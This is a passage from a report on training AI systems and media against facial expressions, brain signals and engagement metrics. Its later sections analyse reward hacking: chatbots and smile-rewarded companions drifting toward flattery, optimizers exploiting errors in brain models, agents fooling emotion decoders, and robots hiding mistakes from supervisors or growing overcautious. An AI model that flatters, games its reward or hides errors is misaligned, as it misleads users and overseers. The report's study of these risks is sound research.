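The highest-scoring pictures often look strange. For one site in PIT, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which in the second was the bird's neck. For another site, one search produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red center, and the other produced a jumble of colors with a similar orange-red patch in the same place. The optimizer had found a small feature that made the neurons fire, and the rest of the picture didn't affect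 the score.

These success rates compare late pictures with early ones from the same search, so they don't show whether the late pictures beat the best photographs. The goldfish result does make that comparison, but for an artificial unit. Wang and Ponce also checked whether the searches had reached a peak by changing the final picture from an object search in small steps in many directions. After successful searches, about half of the changes that affected firing gave the bell-shaped curve expected at a peak, compared with only a quarter after weaker searches.

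### From monkeys to people

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, and a scanner is too slow and expensive for a search that needs thousands of pictures. They therefore use a brain-encoding model, which predicts the brain activity that an image, sound, text or video will produce. The optimizer searches for pictures with high predicted activity, and the researchers may then show the highest-scoring ones to people in a scanner. The brain-encoding model has the same role as a chatbot's reward model, and it creates the same risk that the optimizer will exploit its mistakes.

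Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested optimized images on people in a brain scanner in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*. They built models to predict brain activity, using scans of eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. For each of three brain areas, which respond to faces, bodies and written words, they made 40 synthetic pictures to maximize the predicted activity. For comparison, they chose the 40 photographs with the highest predicted activity out of 72,000. Six new people looked at both sets, along with pictures with average predicted activity.

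Both sets of high-scoring pictures excited their target areas more than the average pictures did. But the synthetic pictures excited the face and body areas no more than the best photographs did, and they excited the word area less. They beat the photographs only in two related areas that the researchers had not targeted. The effect was larger in people whose responses the model predicted more accurately. In a second session, pictures tailored to each person's own face area raised its activity slightly more than pictures tailored to someone else, but the difference was not significant. Tailoring worked better in some later face areas.

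The same laboratory's newer system searches compressed descriptions of image content instead of images themselves, and a separate program then draws the result. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) applied it to six visual areas. Searches to excite the face area moved toward faces, those for a scene area moved toward buildings, and those for the word area produced letter-like shapes. The results also differed among the eight people studied. For two of them, the photographs that scored highest for the face area included young children, and the synthetic pictures exaggerated this.

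These pictures, optimized to excite visual areas, have been tested only in a model. Chen and colleagues scored them with a second brain-encoding model not used in the search. For most people and areas, this model predicted more activity in response to the pictures than to the best photographs.

Researchers used a scanner to test pictures optimized for their effect on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion. They started from 65 photographs with a predicted effect near zero and optimized one copy of each to raise amygdala activity and another to lower it. The copies meant to raise activity showed many human faces with strong emotion, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. The copies meant to lower it showed mostly buildings, vehicles and other structures, with no people.

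Six new participants saw every picture twice. The pictures meant to raise activity clearly produced more of it than the original photographs, but no more than the 65 photographs with the highest predicted activity. The pictures meant to lower activity may have done so, but the difference from the originals could have been due to chance.

Both scanner tests therefore found that optimized images had little or no advantage over the best photographs in the targeted areas, whereas the test within a model did find an advantage. The optimizer may have exploited errors in the model, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The 72,000 photographs may also include some that already excite these areas about as much as any picture can. Six people are too few to rule out a small advantage.

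Late in the amygdala searches, pictures that had started from different photographs often looked very similar. Most of the predicted change had come before then, so the researchers could keep the experiment varied by using the earliest picture that achieved 95 percent of it.

### Optimizing video

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to video. Its optimizer evolves written prompts rather than changing pixels. Each prompt combines choices such as subject, mood, lighting and camera motion. A video generator turns the prompt into a two-second clip, and a brain-encoding model scores the clip by the average activity it predicts in the target area. The optimizer creates each new generation of prompts by mixing choices from the best 30 percent of the previous one and making some random changes. The search uses 400 evaluations to find a good still image, then 200 to find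 how to make it move.

The winning clips for the face area showed faces, and those for an area that responds to social behavior showed people interacting. In one test, every search began from the same still image of two stacked plasticine discs. The discs developed face-like features and moved in coordination when the search targeted the social area, but mostly slid and oscillated when it targeted an area that responds to motion.

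The predicted activity matched or exceeded that for clips from a large video collection and for clips that neuroscientists had designed to excite the same areas. But NEvo's results come only from a model, and Tang and colleagues say experiments on people are still needed.

### Activation is not liking

The macaque experiments didn't measure what the animals preferred, and a neuron that responds to curved edges doesn't fire because the monkey enjoys them. Activity in most of the areas that researchers have targeted in people doesn't indicate enjoyment either. The face area, for example, responds even to the faces of people the viewer dislikes.

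A system rewarded for amygdala activity could increase its reward by showing people something delightful or something horrible, so the amygdala's link to emotion doesn't make it a reliable guide to liking. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, built models of the amygdala from scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer*, then gave the models thousands of standard photographs that other people had rated from unpleasant to pleasant. Predicted activity rose as pleasant pictures became more pleasant and as unpleasant pictures became more unpleasant.

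Jang and Kragel also synthesized pictures for parts of the amygdala, but tested them only in the models. Those models predicted the activity in the scans weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.05, though still clearly better than chance.

### Forecasting choices from brain activity

Some brain activity seems to predict what people will choose. In neuroforecasting, researchers scan a few dozen people and use their average brain activity to forecast the choices of a much larger group. The best predictor has been activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain that becomes more active when people anticipate something good.

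*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) analyzed two such experiments. In one, 37 people in a scanner decided whether to give money to 36 film projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out. In the other, 40 people watched 32 YouTube videos about science and animals, and could skip the rest of each video after the first few seconds. The researchers excluded people who had moved too much or whose personal data were incomplete, leaving 32 people in the first experiment and 33 in the second. They then asked 2,956 people online which projects they preferred, and another 992 whether they would keep watching each video after its first 15 seconds.

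| Measured in the scanned group | Link with online choices, projects | Link with online choices, videos |
|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | 0.32 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) |
| Nucleus accumbens activity | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Medial prefrontal activity | −0.27 (not significant) | −0.19 (not significant) |

The figures are standardized regression coefficients, which show how strongly each measure was associated with online popularity. The scanned group's choices explained 10 percent of the differences in popularity between projects and less than 1 percent of those between videos. Brain activity during only about the first four seconds of each explained 25 percent for projects and 22 percent for videos.

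It seems odd that people's brains could forecast other people's choices better than their own choices do. Genevsky and colleagues explain it by splitting the value of an option into two parts:

value to one person = part shared by most people + part specific to that person

The explanation is that the accumbens reacts early and reflects mainly the part of a reaction that people share, while the medial prefrontal cortex (behind the forehead) and the final decision also reflect personal considerations. Averaging over 33 people removes most individual quirks, since their variance falls to one thirty-third. But it doesn't remove tastes that the 33 share with one another and not with the wider public, and the people scanned were mostly in their twenties.

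Two results support this. Accumbens responses varied less from person to person than medial prefrontal responses did. And in the crowdfunding experiment, the scanned group's choices did forecast the choices of the quarter of online participants most like them in traits such as age and education, but not those of the quarter least like them. The scanned group's accumbens activity forecast both quarters' choices about equally well.

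The number of projects and videos was small, and the scans came from two earlier studies, so these are not new replications. The online participants are also an imperfect stand-in for a real market, since their preferences correlated at only 0.12 and 0.24 with how the same projects and videos had done in the real world.

The original video study, *Brain activity forecasts video engagement in an internet attention market* (Tong, Acikalin and colleagues, 2020), found that brain activity as a video began to play forecast how much time people on the internet spent watching it, while activity during the earlier choice of whether to watch did not. According to Stanford's summary, brain responses and behavior could both forecast how long others would watch a video, but only brain responses forecast its popularity.

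*Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* points out that most neuroforecasting relies on fMRI because it can reach deep brain areas, and that there are still few studies. The outcomes these studies forecast are also forms of engagement. People choose to start or continue a video before they know whether it was worth their time, so accumbens activity may have the same weakness as a click.

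### TRIBE v2 and the replay test

Scanning a few dozen people for every new video would be expensive. If a model could predict their brain activity, anyone with a computer could make the forecast. Meta released the best-known candidate, TRIBE v2, on 26 March 2026, according to Skeptiklog (2026).

d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works. Three existing AI models process a video's images, sound and words. A transformer combines their outputs and predicts the fMRI signal at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. The project used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It trained the model on 25 of them, most of whom had spent many hours in a scanner, and used the other 695 mainly to test it.

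In the cleanest of the test datasets, TRIBE v2's predictions had a correlation of nearly 0.4 with the average response of people whose scans weren't in its training data. A typical individual's own scan had about half that correlation with the average. The model also reproduced classic findings, such as which areas respond to faces and places. Its accuracy was two to three times lower for structures below the brain's surface. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) notes that the original tests also left out three well-established features of how the brain organizes sight and sound. A more basic limitation, according to d'Ascoli and colleagues, is that the model treats the brain as a passive observer and doesn't predict what people do.

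Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested whether the predictions say anything about behavior. They ran the released model on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy and lectures. YouTube publishes a graph for many videos of which moments viewers replay most, and the researchers compared it with a single number for each second of predicted brain activity:

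drive = √((P₁² + P₂² + … + Pₙ²)/n)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the predicted responses at the n points on the brain's surface. Because each response is squared, a drop in activity counts as much as an equal rise. If half the points are at +3 and half at −3, the drive is 3, the same as if all were at +3.

Replays are most common near the start of many videos, and the predicted brain response often declines as a video goes on. The two can therefore correlate even if the brain model can't predict which moments people replay. Sahu and Pandey removed this general trend from both before comparing them. The average correlation was then 0.058, too small to distinguish from zero. The loudness of the soundtrack gave a similar correlation, 0.040. Their analysis ruled out correlations above about 0.14, a level that would account for only 2 percent of the variation in replays, but it could not rule out a correlation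 of 0.1.

The researchers trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of brain activity, but it learned the typical shape of a replay graph instead. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos it hadn't seen, and so did a prediction that ignored the brain and used only the average replay curve of the other videos. Once the researchers removed the typical shape more thoroughly, the model's predictions fit a video's own graph no better than another video's.

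The replay test doesn't contradict neuroforecasting. The predictions that Sahu and Pandey used left out the nucleus accumbens because it lies below the brain's surface. Neuroforecasting is also mostly used to predict which video people will choose, while the main replay test measured whether the predictions matched the moment they will go back to. The researchers also compared the predictions with total views and likes and found no link, but all 48 videos were already popular, which makes differences hard to detect.

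*Engaging narratives evoke similar neural activity and lead to similar time perception* recorded EEG from 20 people watching the same videos and found that the similarity of their brain signals predicted how engaging each moment was. The released version of TRIBE v2 predicts only an average person's brain responses, so it can't show how similar different people's responses are. Sahu and Pandey therefore built separate models of four people and measured how closely the predicted responses matched, but this similarity didn't predict replays either. They suspect that training a model to predict typical responses removes the variation that behavior depends on.

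### Scoring videos with a brain model

Meta has not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool, according to The Keyword, but other people began using it to score content within weeks of its release. *Meta Built a Brain Simulator* (Ethan, April 2026) describes running every short video through the model before publishing it. Ethan looks for stretches where the model predicts low brain activity, assumes that viewers will scroll away there, rewrites those stretches and scores the video again. The monkey experiments used the same loop, but here a person is the optimizer and a model replaces the neuron.

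Several small tools offer similar scores. Bhartiya's *TRIBE Virality* scores short videos from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to spread, though its page showed only 11 runs. *TRIBE2* is described as predicting where a video loses the viewer. *Ad Brain Scorer* gives advertisements seven scores, including one for "Reward & Motivation". That score uses areas on the brain's surface because the model's surface output doesn't include the nucleus accumbens. Sahu and Pandey tested a neighboring surface area associated with value and found that it didn't predict replays.

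The replay test didn't evaluate these tools' own formulas, but it gives little reason to trust them. Sahu and Pandey warn that a reliable predictor of this kind could help people make manipulative media, though they note that their result lessens this concern for the method they tested. A video maker could check the scores by comparing watch time for the original and rewritten versions in an A/B test.

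## Which parts of the engagement record carry over to facial and neural rewards?

The engagement record is good evidence that an agent rewarded by faces or brain signals will learn to produce whatever moves the measurement, if it has enough data and freedom. It is a poor guide to which behaviors the agent will learn, because clicks, smiles and error signals mislead for different reasons. X's feed provoked outrage, but a smile-rewarded robot won't necessarily do the same.

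### The argument by analogy

Written out in full, the argument from feeds and chatbots to these agents is:

1. Systems trained to maximize clicks, watch time, hearts and thumbs-up drifted toward whatever raised those reactions, at some cost to what people wanted.
2. They drifted because such reactions only partly reflect what people value, and the systems found ways to raise the rest.
3. Facial expressions and brain signals also only partly reflect what people value.
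4. Agents trained on them will find ways to raise the rest.
5. These agents will therefore drift too.

The record for clicks and thumbs-up ratings shows systems drifting from what people want in some areas but not all, and a conclusion about faces can't be any stronger. Twitter's ranking selected political tweets that people wanted less than those in a chronological feed, but it seems to have done slightly better on everything else. Meta's chatbots trained on heart reactions lost only a little helpfulness. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 was a more dramatic failure, but the company had changed several things at once, so user ratings may not have been the only cause.

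The best evidence that users' reactions caused a system's behavior is Meta's chatbot that kept saying "bye", because the researchers could trace this to users who left hearts on goodbyes. The claim that angry replies led X to promote ragebait in its feed depends mostly on a correlation and a former executive's word.

Emotion researchers have argued for decades about whether facial expressions and brain signals reflect what people value. Whether agents could exploit any mismatch between these signals and what people value depends on practical matters, such as how many reactions the agents get and how well they can read them.

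### How the signals compare

| | Clicks and watch time | Thumbs and hearts | Faces | Brain signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they record | A choice to open or continue | A deliberate mark of approval | Muscle movements, with many possible causes | Electrical activity or blood flow, with many possible causes |
| Can a person withhold them? | Yes, item by item | Yes, and nearly everyone does | Partly, or by covering the camera | Only by taking off the equipment |
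| How often they occur | With every item shown | On about 1 in 1,000 answers at Meta | Whenever the face is in view | Whenever the person wears the equipment |
| How well a system reads them | The act almost perfectly, the reason poorly | The act almost perfectly, the reason poorly | Weakly from one face, better from an average of many | From near chance to about 90 percent, depending on the method |
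| People involved | Billions | Hundreds of millions | Usually tens per experiment | Usually 10 to 40 per experiment |
| How far ahead the system plans | Usually one item, with product tests over weeks | Usually one answer, with product tests over days or weeks | From one drawing to one taxi ride | From one picture to one robot task |

Facial reactions can be recorded far more often than users click hearts, which makes drift more likely. Suppose a companion app has 1,000 users who each get 100 replies a day. At the rate Meta saw, about 100 of those 100,000 replies would get a heart. Cameras could record a facial reaction to nearly all of them, and in ten days would collect about a million reactions, as many examples as Meta used to train its heart model. A small company could therefore gather as much data with cameras as a very large one gathers from hearts.

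A longer planning horizon may also make drift more likely. Many feeds score each item on its own, but a robot that learns by reinforcement usually adds up its reward over a whole task, so it can accept a frown now if that leads to more smiles later. The tasks so far have been short. An agent that planned over months would have a reason to change what makes its owner smile, for example by building up private jokes that nobody else could tell.

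Drift is less likely with facial and neural rewards, at least for now, because they come from fewer people and the decoders are noisy. A ranker that learns from billions of people can detect that one kind of post gets 1 percent more replies. An agent with 20 viewers and a noisy decoder can't detect such a small difference, so it can't exploit it. This protection would disappear if cameras or headsets that feed a learning system became common.

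### The case for reading the body

The best-known advocate of training AI on bodily signals is Alan Cowen, a psychologist and former Google scientist who founded Hume AI, a New York company that measures emotional expression. According to Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming*, Cowen complained in 2024 that AI systems were "guided by superficial human ratings and instructions, which are error-prone", and he wanted AI to learn from "proxies of human happiness". In an interview with the publication Every, he equated a person's preference with whatever will make them happier, more amused or more awed.

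A camera might detect a smile behind one reply to a post and a scowl behind another, and a ranker with that information would be less likely to promote ragebait. For replies, though, a program could also analyze the text without a camera. Facial data has a greater advantage when a person writes nothing, such as when they watch a video to the end with growing irritation.

Cowen's definition of a preference is harder to accept. Someone who asks whether their business plan will work may want the truth even if it makes them miserable for a week. Training an assistant only on their facial expression would penalize it for telling them that truth.

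Maël Donoso, of Ouroboros Neurotechnologies in Lausanne, makes a similar case for brain data in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Everything people deliberately write, say or rate comes from activity in their brains, so brain recordings could contain information that never reaches a rating, such as how confident the rater was or how much effort the judgment took. Donoso argues that ratings "only capture partial valuation processes".

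The proposal, which Donoso calls reinforcement learning from human brain, adds one term to the quantity that chatbot training usually maximizes:

R(x, y) + α × B(x, y) − β × KL

R and the KL penalty work as before. B is a number derived from activity in brain areas associated with value, such as the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and the weight α sets how much B counts. Paid raters would wear EEG caps or lie in an fMRI scanner while judging answers. Donoso expects EEG to add little to the cost of rating sessions, which are already expensive.

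For new answers, a second model would have to predict B. Donoso mentions TRIBE v2 as a possible starting point, but its main output leaves out the ventral striatum.

Whether the extra term would help depends on whether the brain signal has the same errors as the rating. Suppose a rating is the sum of an answer's value to the person, its flattery and random noise, which are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 2. A brain signal is the sum of the same value, the same flattery and its own noise, also with a variance of 2. A system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

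| What the system uses | Winner's expected value | Winner's expected flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Rating only | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Average of rating and brain signal | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| The same average, if the brain ignores flattery | 2.16 | 1.08 |

In the middle row, the brain signal cancels some of the noise, and the system improves equally at finding flattery and finding value. The brain signal corrects the rating only in the last row. Donoso's paper is purely theoretical, so it can't show which row is closest to the truth. The brain seems unlikely to ignore flattery, given how much people enjoy it.

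The ventral striatum is also an awkward choice for correcting engagement metrics. Activity in the nucleus accumbens predicts which videos strangers will choose to watch, so a reward based on it might amount to a better predictor of clicks. Donoso notes that the ventral striatum is also involved in novelty-seeking, and suggests recording signals of novelty, effort and self-control at the same time to separate them from value. In principle, this could help distinguish impulse from considered preference, which isn't possible from clicks alone. But it would require fMRI, and Donoso concedes that inferring a mental process from activity in one brain region isn't straightforward.

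A more modest idea in the same paper seems safer. A system could weight each rating by signs of the rater's confidence. An exciting answer would then get no reward for being exciting, because the brain signal would only change how much a deliberate rating counts.

### What Hume AI has published and what it sells

Hume built a product on Cowen's idea. Hume AI's earlier product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, advertised a voice assistant that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve by optimizing for happiness and satisfaction". Lawyer.com used Hume's technology to improve its telephone line, Marketplace (2024) reported, and Cowen hoped eventually to see personal assistants that really understand what people want. Hume's tools could also serve other goals. Union Square Ventures (2023), a Hume investor, described a way to adapt Hume's models "to drive specific metrics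 in any application", presumably including minutes spent.

Hume doesn't appear to have published a trial showing that people were better off with an assistant trained on their expressions than with an ordinary one. Its published results are about measurement. For example, the company reported that using callers' voices to classify the quality of Lawyer.com's support calls produced 2.8 times fewer errors than using language alone. That is some evidence that tone carries information that words don't, but it doesn't show that using tone improves the calls.

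The most informative results are in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024), which Cowen wrote with colleagues at Hume and outside researchers. They showed 2,185 short videos of things like births, accidents and practical jokes to about 1,400 people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and recorded 45,231 reactions by webcam. Participants chose from 34 emotions to describe what they had felt, and the researchers tested how well facial expressions predicted those reports.

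One American's facial expressions predicted the average American's reported feelings about a video with a correlation of 0.26. In Japan the figure was 0.14. Averaging expressions over a large number of people would raise the correlations to an estimated 0.70 in the US and 0.80 in Japan. Averaging helps this much because people react to the same video so differently. A single American recording captured only 14.5 percent of the relevant variation in the average expression. By the paper's formula for averaging, ten American faces would give a correlation of about 0.56 and a hundred about 0.68, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen people.

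These figures measure how well faces predict what the average viewer felt. They don't measure how well a companion could tell what its own user feels, which Cowen's assistant would have to do. They suggest that facial rewards would work better for a film that thousands of people watch than for a conversation with one person, unless the system could learn that person's habits over time.

Cowen and colleagues also found that expressions of emotions such as joy and disgust were much more intense in North America and Europe than in Japan. Models trained in one country worked much better in another once the difference in intensity was removed. A system that added up the strength of smiles would learn mostly from its most expressive users, just as one that adds up minutes learns mostly from its heaviest users.

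Hume AI itself cautions in *About the Science* that its models' labels "should not be treated as direct inferences of emotional experience", because they reflect how people tend to label a given expression. A high score for joy therefore means that observers would probably call the face joyful.

eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Cowen and several engineers left for Google DeepMind in January 2026 under a licensing agreement. Hume AI's *About* now describes the company as a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI. Its *Expression Measurement API* still offers scores for 48 facial expressions and 413 vocal ones, from recordings or live streams. But Hume also sells evaluations by trained raters, and the reward it now recommends comes from people who listen to recordings and label them. Hume AI's *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property,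 Not a Prompt* argues that such a reward must be based on large-scale human judgment.

The labels are probably more detailed than the ratings Cowen called superficial, but they are still explicit feedback. The company with perhaps the best tools for training AI on users' expressions now emphasizes something else. This is weak evidence against learning from spontaneous reactions, because a company can change its business for many reasons, including the departure of its founder.

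### What a smile is evidence of

People smile when they are frustrated. In *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*, Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) asked 27 graduate students at MIT to test a web form designed to infuriate them. The form rejected the date for not following a format it had never specified, then showed a nearly unreadable CAPTCHA and rejected every solution. It also displayed a made-up claim that 94.5 percent of earlier participants had finished in under two minutes. Each student, alone in the room, then explained to a camera why they had failed.

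In one experiment, close to 90 percent of participants smiled even though they reported being very frustrated. In a separate experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating memory and tried to show their frustration, and close to 90 percent of them did not smile. This difference matters for anyone who trains a decoder on acted expressions. The best program distinguished frustration, delight and a neutral state 88 percent of the time when people were acting, but only 48 percent when the feelings were real. Always guessing the most common state would have been right 38 percent of the time.

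The researchers suggest that the students may have been coping, or being polite to an imagined listener. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who believed their friends were watching the same pleasant video in another room smiled as much as people whose friends were sitting beside them. If smiles are partly messages to other people, people will often smile at an agent with a face or a voice for social reasons.

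Rewarding a robot for every smile could therefore teach it absurd behavior. For example, if half of its listeners smiled at a decent joke but 90 percent smiled when it botched a simple request for the fifth time, the robot would learn to botch requests.

Better decoding might solve that problem. In one test, delighted smiles tended to build gradually, and the best of four programs used such patterns to tell them from frustrated smiles 92 percent of the time. Ten human judges averaged 69 percent. But the test had only 34 clips, and the frustrated ones averaged about 7 seconds, compared with 14 for the delighted ones. The program padded shorter clips with zeros, so it may have learned partly from clip length. All the delighted smiles also came from people watching a video of a laughing baby, so the program could have been recognizing the activity rather than the feeling.

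The larger literature supports a middle position. Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and three colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotions in 2019 and concluded that typical studies miss much of the variety in how people show and interpret emotions, according to a summary by the Association for Psychological Science. Expressions of the same emotion differ between cultures, between situations and between people who go through the same event, and a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion, according to a summary by Northeastern University. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) examined actors' portrayals of 13 emotions and found that even these were moderately consistent only for fear, happiness and surprise.

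Faces can still be informative. Most scientists consider expressions meaningful even if they don't match six basic emotions one to one, according to a commentary on Barrett's review described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*. The commentary recommends measuring the voice, head and body as well. Happiness was also one of the three emotions that actors portrayed fairly consistently, which helps the case for rewarding smiles. In the study of AI-drawn sketches, viewers' expressions were a rough guide to their own ratings. Faces only partly reflect what people value, as the analogy requires, but the same is true of almost everything else a machine could measure.

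### Posing and protest

People also change their expressions when they know a machine is tracking them. Visitors to an Amsterdam museum exaggerated theirs when they thought they were training an agent. Some people in early versions of Cowen and colleagues' study suppressed theirs, so the researchers added an instruction to react expressively. That instruction may have made the study's correlations higher than they would be for people relaxing at home.

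People can pose their expressions, which makes a smile weaker evidence of feeling but gives them some control over the feedback they give. Someone who knows that a robot learns from frowns can frown on purpose to show disapproval, just as they would click a thumbs-down.

Brain signals mostly don't allow this kind of protest. Donoso considers it an advantage that they are automatic, because they require no intent and may be more objective. But this also means that a person can't disown a reaction. Someone who is trying to quit gambling may respond strongly to a picture of a roulette wheel and still want never to see another. With clicks, they can look away and not click, and the system will eventually learn from that. An EEG or fMRI reward would register the response anyway. Donoso recognizes the danger and calls for strong protection of freedom of thought, because brain data could reveal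 what people are about to do.

### Fooling the decoder

A feed's server records clicks almost perfectly, so a system rewarded for clicks has to get people to click, even if it does so with a misleading thumbnail. An agent rewarded for happiness measured from faces or brain activity can also cause a reading of happiness in someone who isn't happy. This is the largest difference between the two kinds of reward, and the engagement record contains little evidence about it.

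Decoders have many weaknesses that have nothing to do with feelings. Emotion Researcher's *Emotion Recognition ≠ Emotion Understanding* describes how details of the recording environment or a person's appearance can bias the results, as when a picture of Abraham Lincoln confused the face detector. A program that can only choose jokes can't exploit such a flaw, but a household robot could do so by choosing where to stand, how to light the room and what to put in the background.

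A decoder's high average accuracy offers limited protection. Suppose an agent can try 1,000 behaviors, and the decoder correctly reads people's reactions to 990 of them. The other ten make people grimace, and the decoder always mistakes the grimace for a smile. The decoder is 99 percent accurate, but an agent that tries every behavior and keeps the highest-scoring ones may end up with those ten.

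Nobody has yet observed an agent doing this to a live camera or EEG cap, but similar things have happened with models that predict reactions. Adding "Haha!" to a reply raised the predicted laughter of a simulated audience. Images optimized to excite a brain area beat the best photographs when another model scored them, but had little or no advantage in people's brains. In both cases the optimizer could query a fixed model without limit. It would have far fewer chances to find mistakes with a live viewer, so the risk is greatest for systems like Donoso's, where a model predicts the brain signal during training.

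### Three predictions

These predictions are inferences from the engagement record and from small experiments with facial and brain signals. Nobody has observed the outcomes, and the percentages are rough judgments. All three predictions assume that the system keeps learning for months, from many people, and can vary its behavior widely.

A companion rewarded for smiles would probably become more flattering, more jokey and less willing to deliver bad news. Rewarding hearts and thumbs had similar effects for much the same reasons, so about 80 percent confidence seems reasonable if no strong second reward opposes the drift. Some of Hoque and colleagues' students began their complaints with a big social smile and then hardly smiled again. A smile-rewarded companion might therefore also learn to keep restarting the conversation, much as Meta's chatbot learned to keep ending it.

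It is much less clear that the average user would be worse off, and a fair guess at the chance of that is one in three. People often smile because they are enjoying themselves, and viewers preferred the sketches improved using smiles. To test the main prediction, a company could randomly assign several thousand people to a companion trained on smiles or the same companion trained on deliberate ratings. The prediction would be wrong if the smile-trained version drew clearly more smiles after six months, but judges who didn't know which version was which found it no more flattering and just as frank. If smiles hadn't increased, the test would show only that the training had failed.

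Media rewarded for arousal would become more intense. This is about 90 percent likely, since intensity is nearly what the reward measures. Both pleasant and unpleasant extremes should become more common, because models of the amygdala predict a stronger response to both. Whether people would want the result is a separate question, and here arousal looks like a worse reward than engagement. In the earlier model of selection, a reaction was the sum of value and arousal. If arousal alone is the reward, the expected value of an item with arousal a is

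E[V | A = a] = a × cov(V, A) / var(A)

Ranking by arousal does harm whenever value and arousal are negatively correlated, whereas ranking by engagement did harm only when the correlation was below −0.5. At a correlation of −0.2, the top item of 1,000 has an expected value of about 0.95 when ranked by engagement and about −0.65 when ranked by arousal. It therefore seems about 70 percent likely that people would say they want arousal-optimized videos less than videos chosen by engagement. They might want the arousal-optimized videos more in topics where value and arousal go together, such as action films.

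The prediction that rewarding arousal would lead to compulsive use is less certain, perhaps 50% likely, because engagement metrics reward keeping viewers watching, while an arousal reward doesn't depend on whether the viewer leaves afterwards. A randomized comparison could refute the prediction about what viewers want if, when asked a day later, they were at least as glad to have seen the videos optimized for arousal as those chosen by engagement.

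Robots corrected by error signals should drift in a different direction from feeds. A strong reaction doesn't raise their reward, so they have no incentive to flatter or provoke. They do score better when the person doesn't notice a mistake. With the earlier classifier, which flagged 80 percent of wrong moves and 20 percent of right ones as errors, a robot loses an average of 0.8 points for a mistake in plain view. It loses only 0.2 for a mistake the person doesn't notice because it happens behind a cupboard door, the same as for a correct move.

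Such a robot could earn more reward by working slowly, by making only familiar movements, or by doing nothing if its reward for finishing the task is too small. It also gains when its supervisor gets bored and stops paying attention. Excessive caution is the most likely problem, at about 70 percent when the error signal has a large weight. Hidden mistakes are less likely, at perhaps 25 percent, because most robots have little control over what their supervisors can see. A long trial with live EEG could test both predictions if engineers inspected all the work afterwards. The first would be wrong if the robot finished as many tasks as one trained without the signal, and the second if its unnoticed mistakes became rarer as quickly as its noticed ones.

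## What has reduced the drift, and would it work for faces and brains?

Social media companies have reduced drift by ranking content partly on signals other than the reaction that caused it, such as survey answers, quality scores or behavior over many months. The measured gains are mostly small, but some had no long-term downside. Most of these remedies could also help agents rewarded by smiles or brain signals, as long as someone keeps asking people what they think. Flattery is the hardest problem to fix this way, because flattered people smile, come back and give good ratings.

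### Surveys and quality scores

To rank by survey, a platform predicts how each person would answer a question, such as whether a post was worth their time, and adds that prediction to the ranking score as a weighted term. A quality score, such as an estimate of how likely a headline is to be clickbait, rates the item and is the same for every viewer.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combined published and leaked evidence with the experience of staff from seven platforms. Five of those platforms were already using surveys about individual items. YouTube has long ranked videos partly by predicted survey answers, but the paper's evidence doesn't include a figure for how much this changed what people watched, so other trials are more informative.

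| Change | Effect on content or opinions | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicted "worth your time" answers (2020) | 12% fewer views of misinformation over 15 days | Not given |
| Facebook used predicted dislikes, based on signals such as people closing a post (2022) | 8–10% less viral inflammatory content, and "worth your time" answers up 3.3% | Not given |
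| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Not given | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks, but up after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality scores for a test group | Not given | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month, but activity down after two years |

The two longer tests suggest that demoting bad content reduces use at first and increases it later. A company that tests each change for two weeks would see only the initial drop. The evidence for surveys is weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

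Predicted survey answers are also imprecise. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers. Even so, these predictions can help where reactions are misleading. In the earlier example of 1,000 items in which value and arousal conflicted, ranking by reactions picked an item with an expected value of −0.4. If survey answers measured value accurately, ranking by these predictions would pick one worth 0.2 × 3.24, or about 0.65. But where value and arousal were independent, ranking by reactions picked an item worth 1.45, so a platform that ignored reactions everywhere would do worse on items like these. Changing the weights by topic makes more sense. In 2021 Facebook stopped promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares, and two other platforms at the workshop said they also ranked political and health content differently.

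A survey's usefulness depends heavily on the question it asks. People asked to rate something from one to five tend to answer four or five, so YouTube at one point offered choices up to "absolutely outstanding". General questions about a platform are even less sensitive. When Facebook compared its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with the old one in 2018, the new ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5 percent, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Facebook's own data scientists later warned about the new formula, but those surveys had given the company no reason to drop it.

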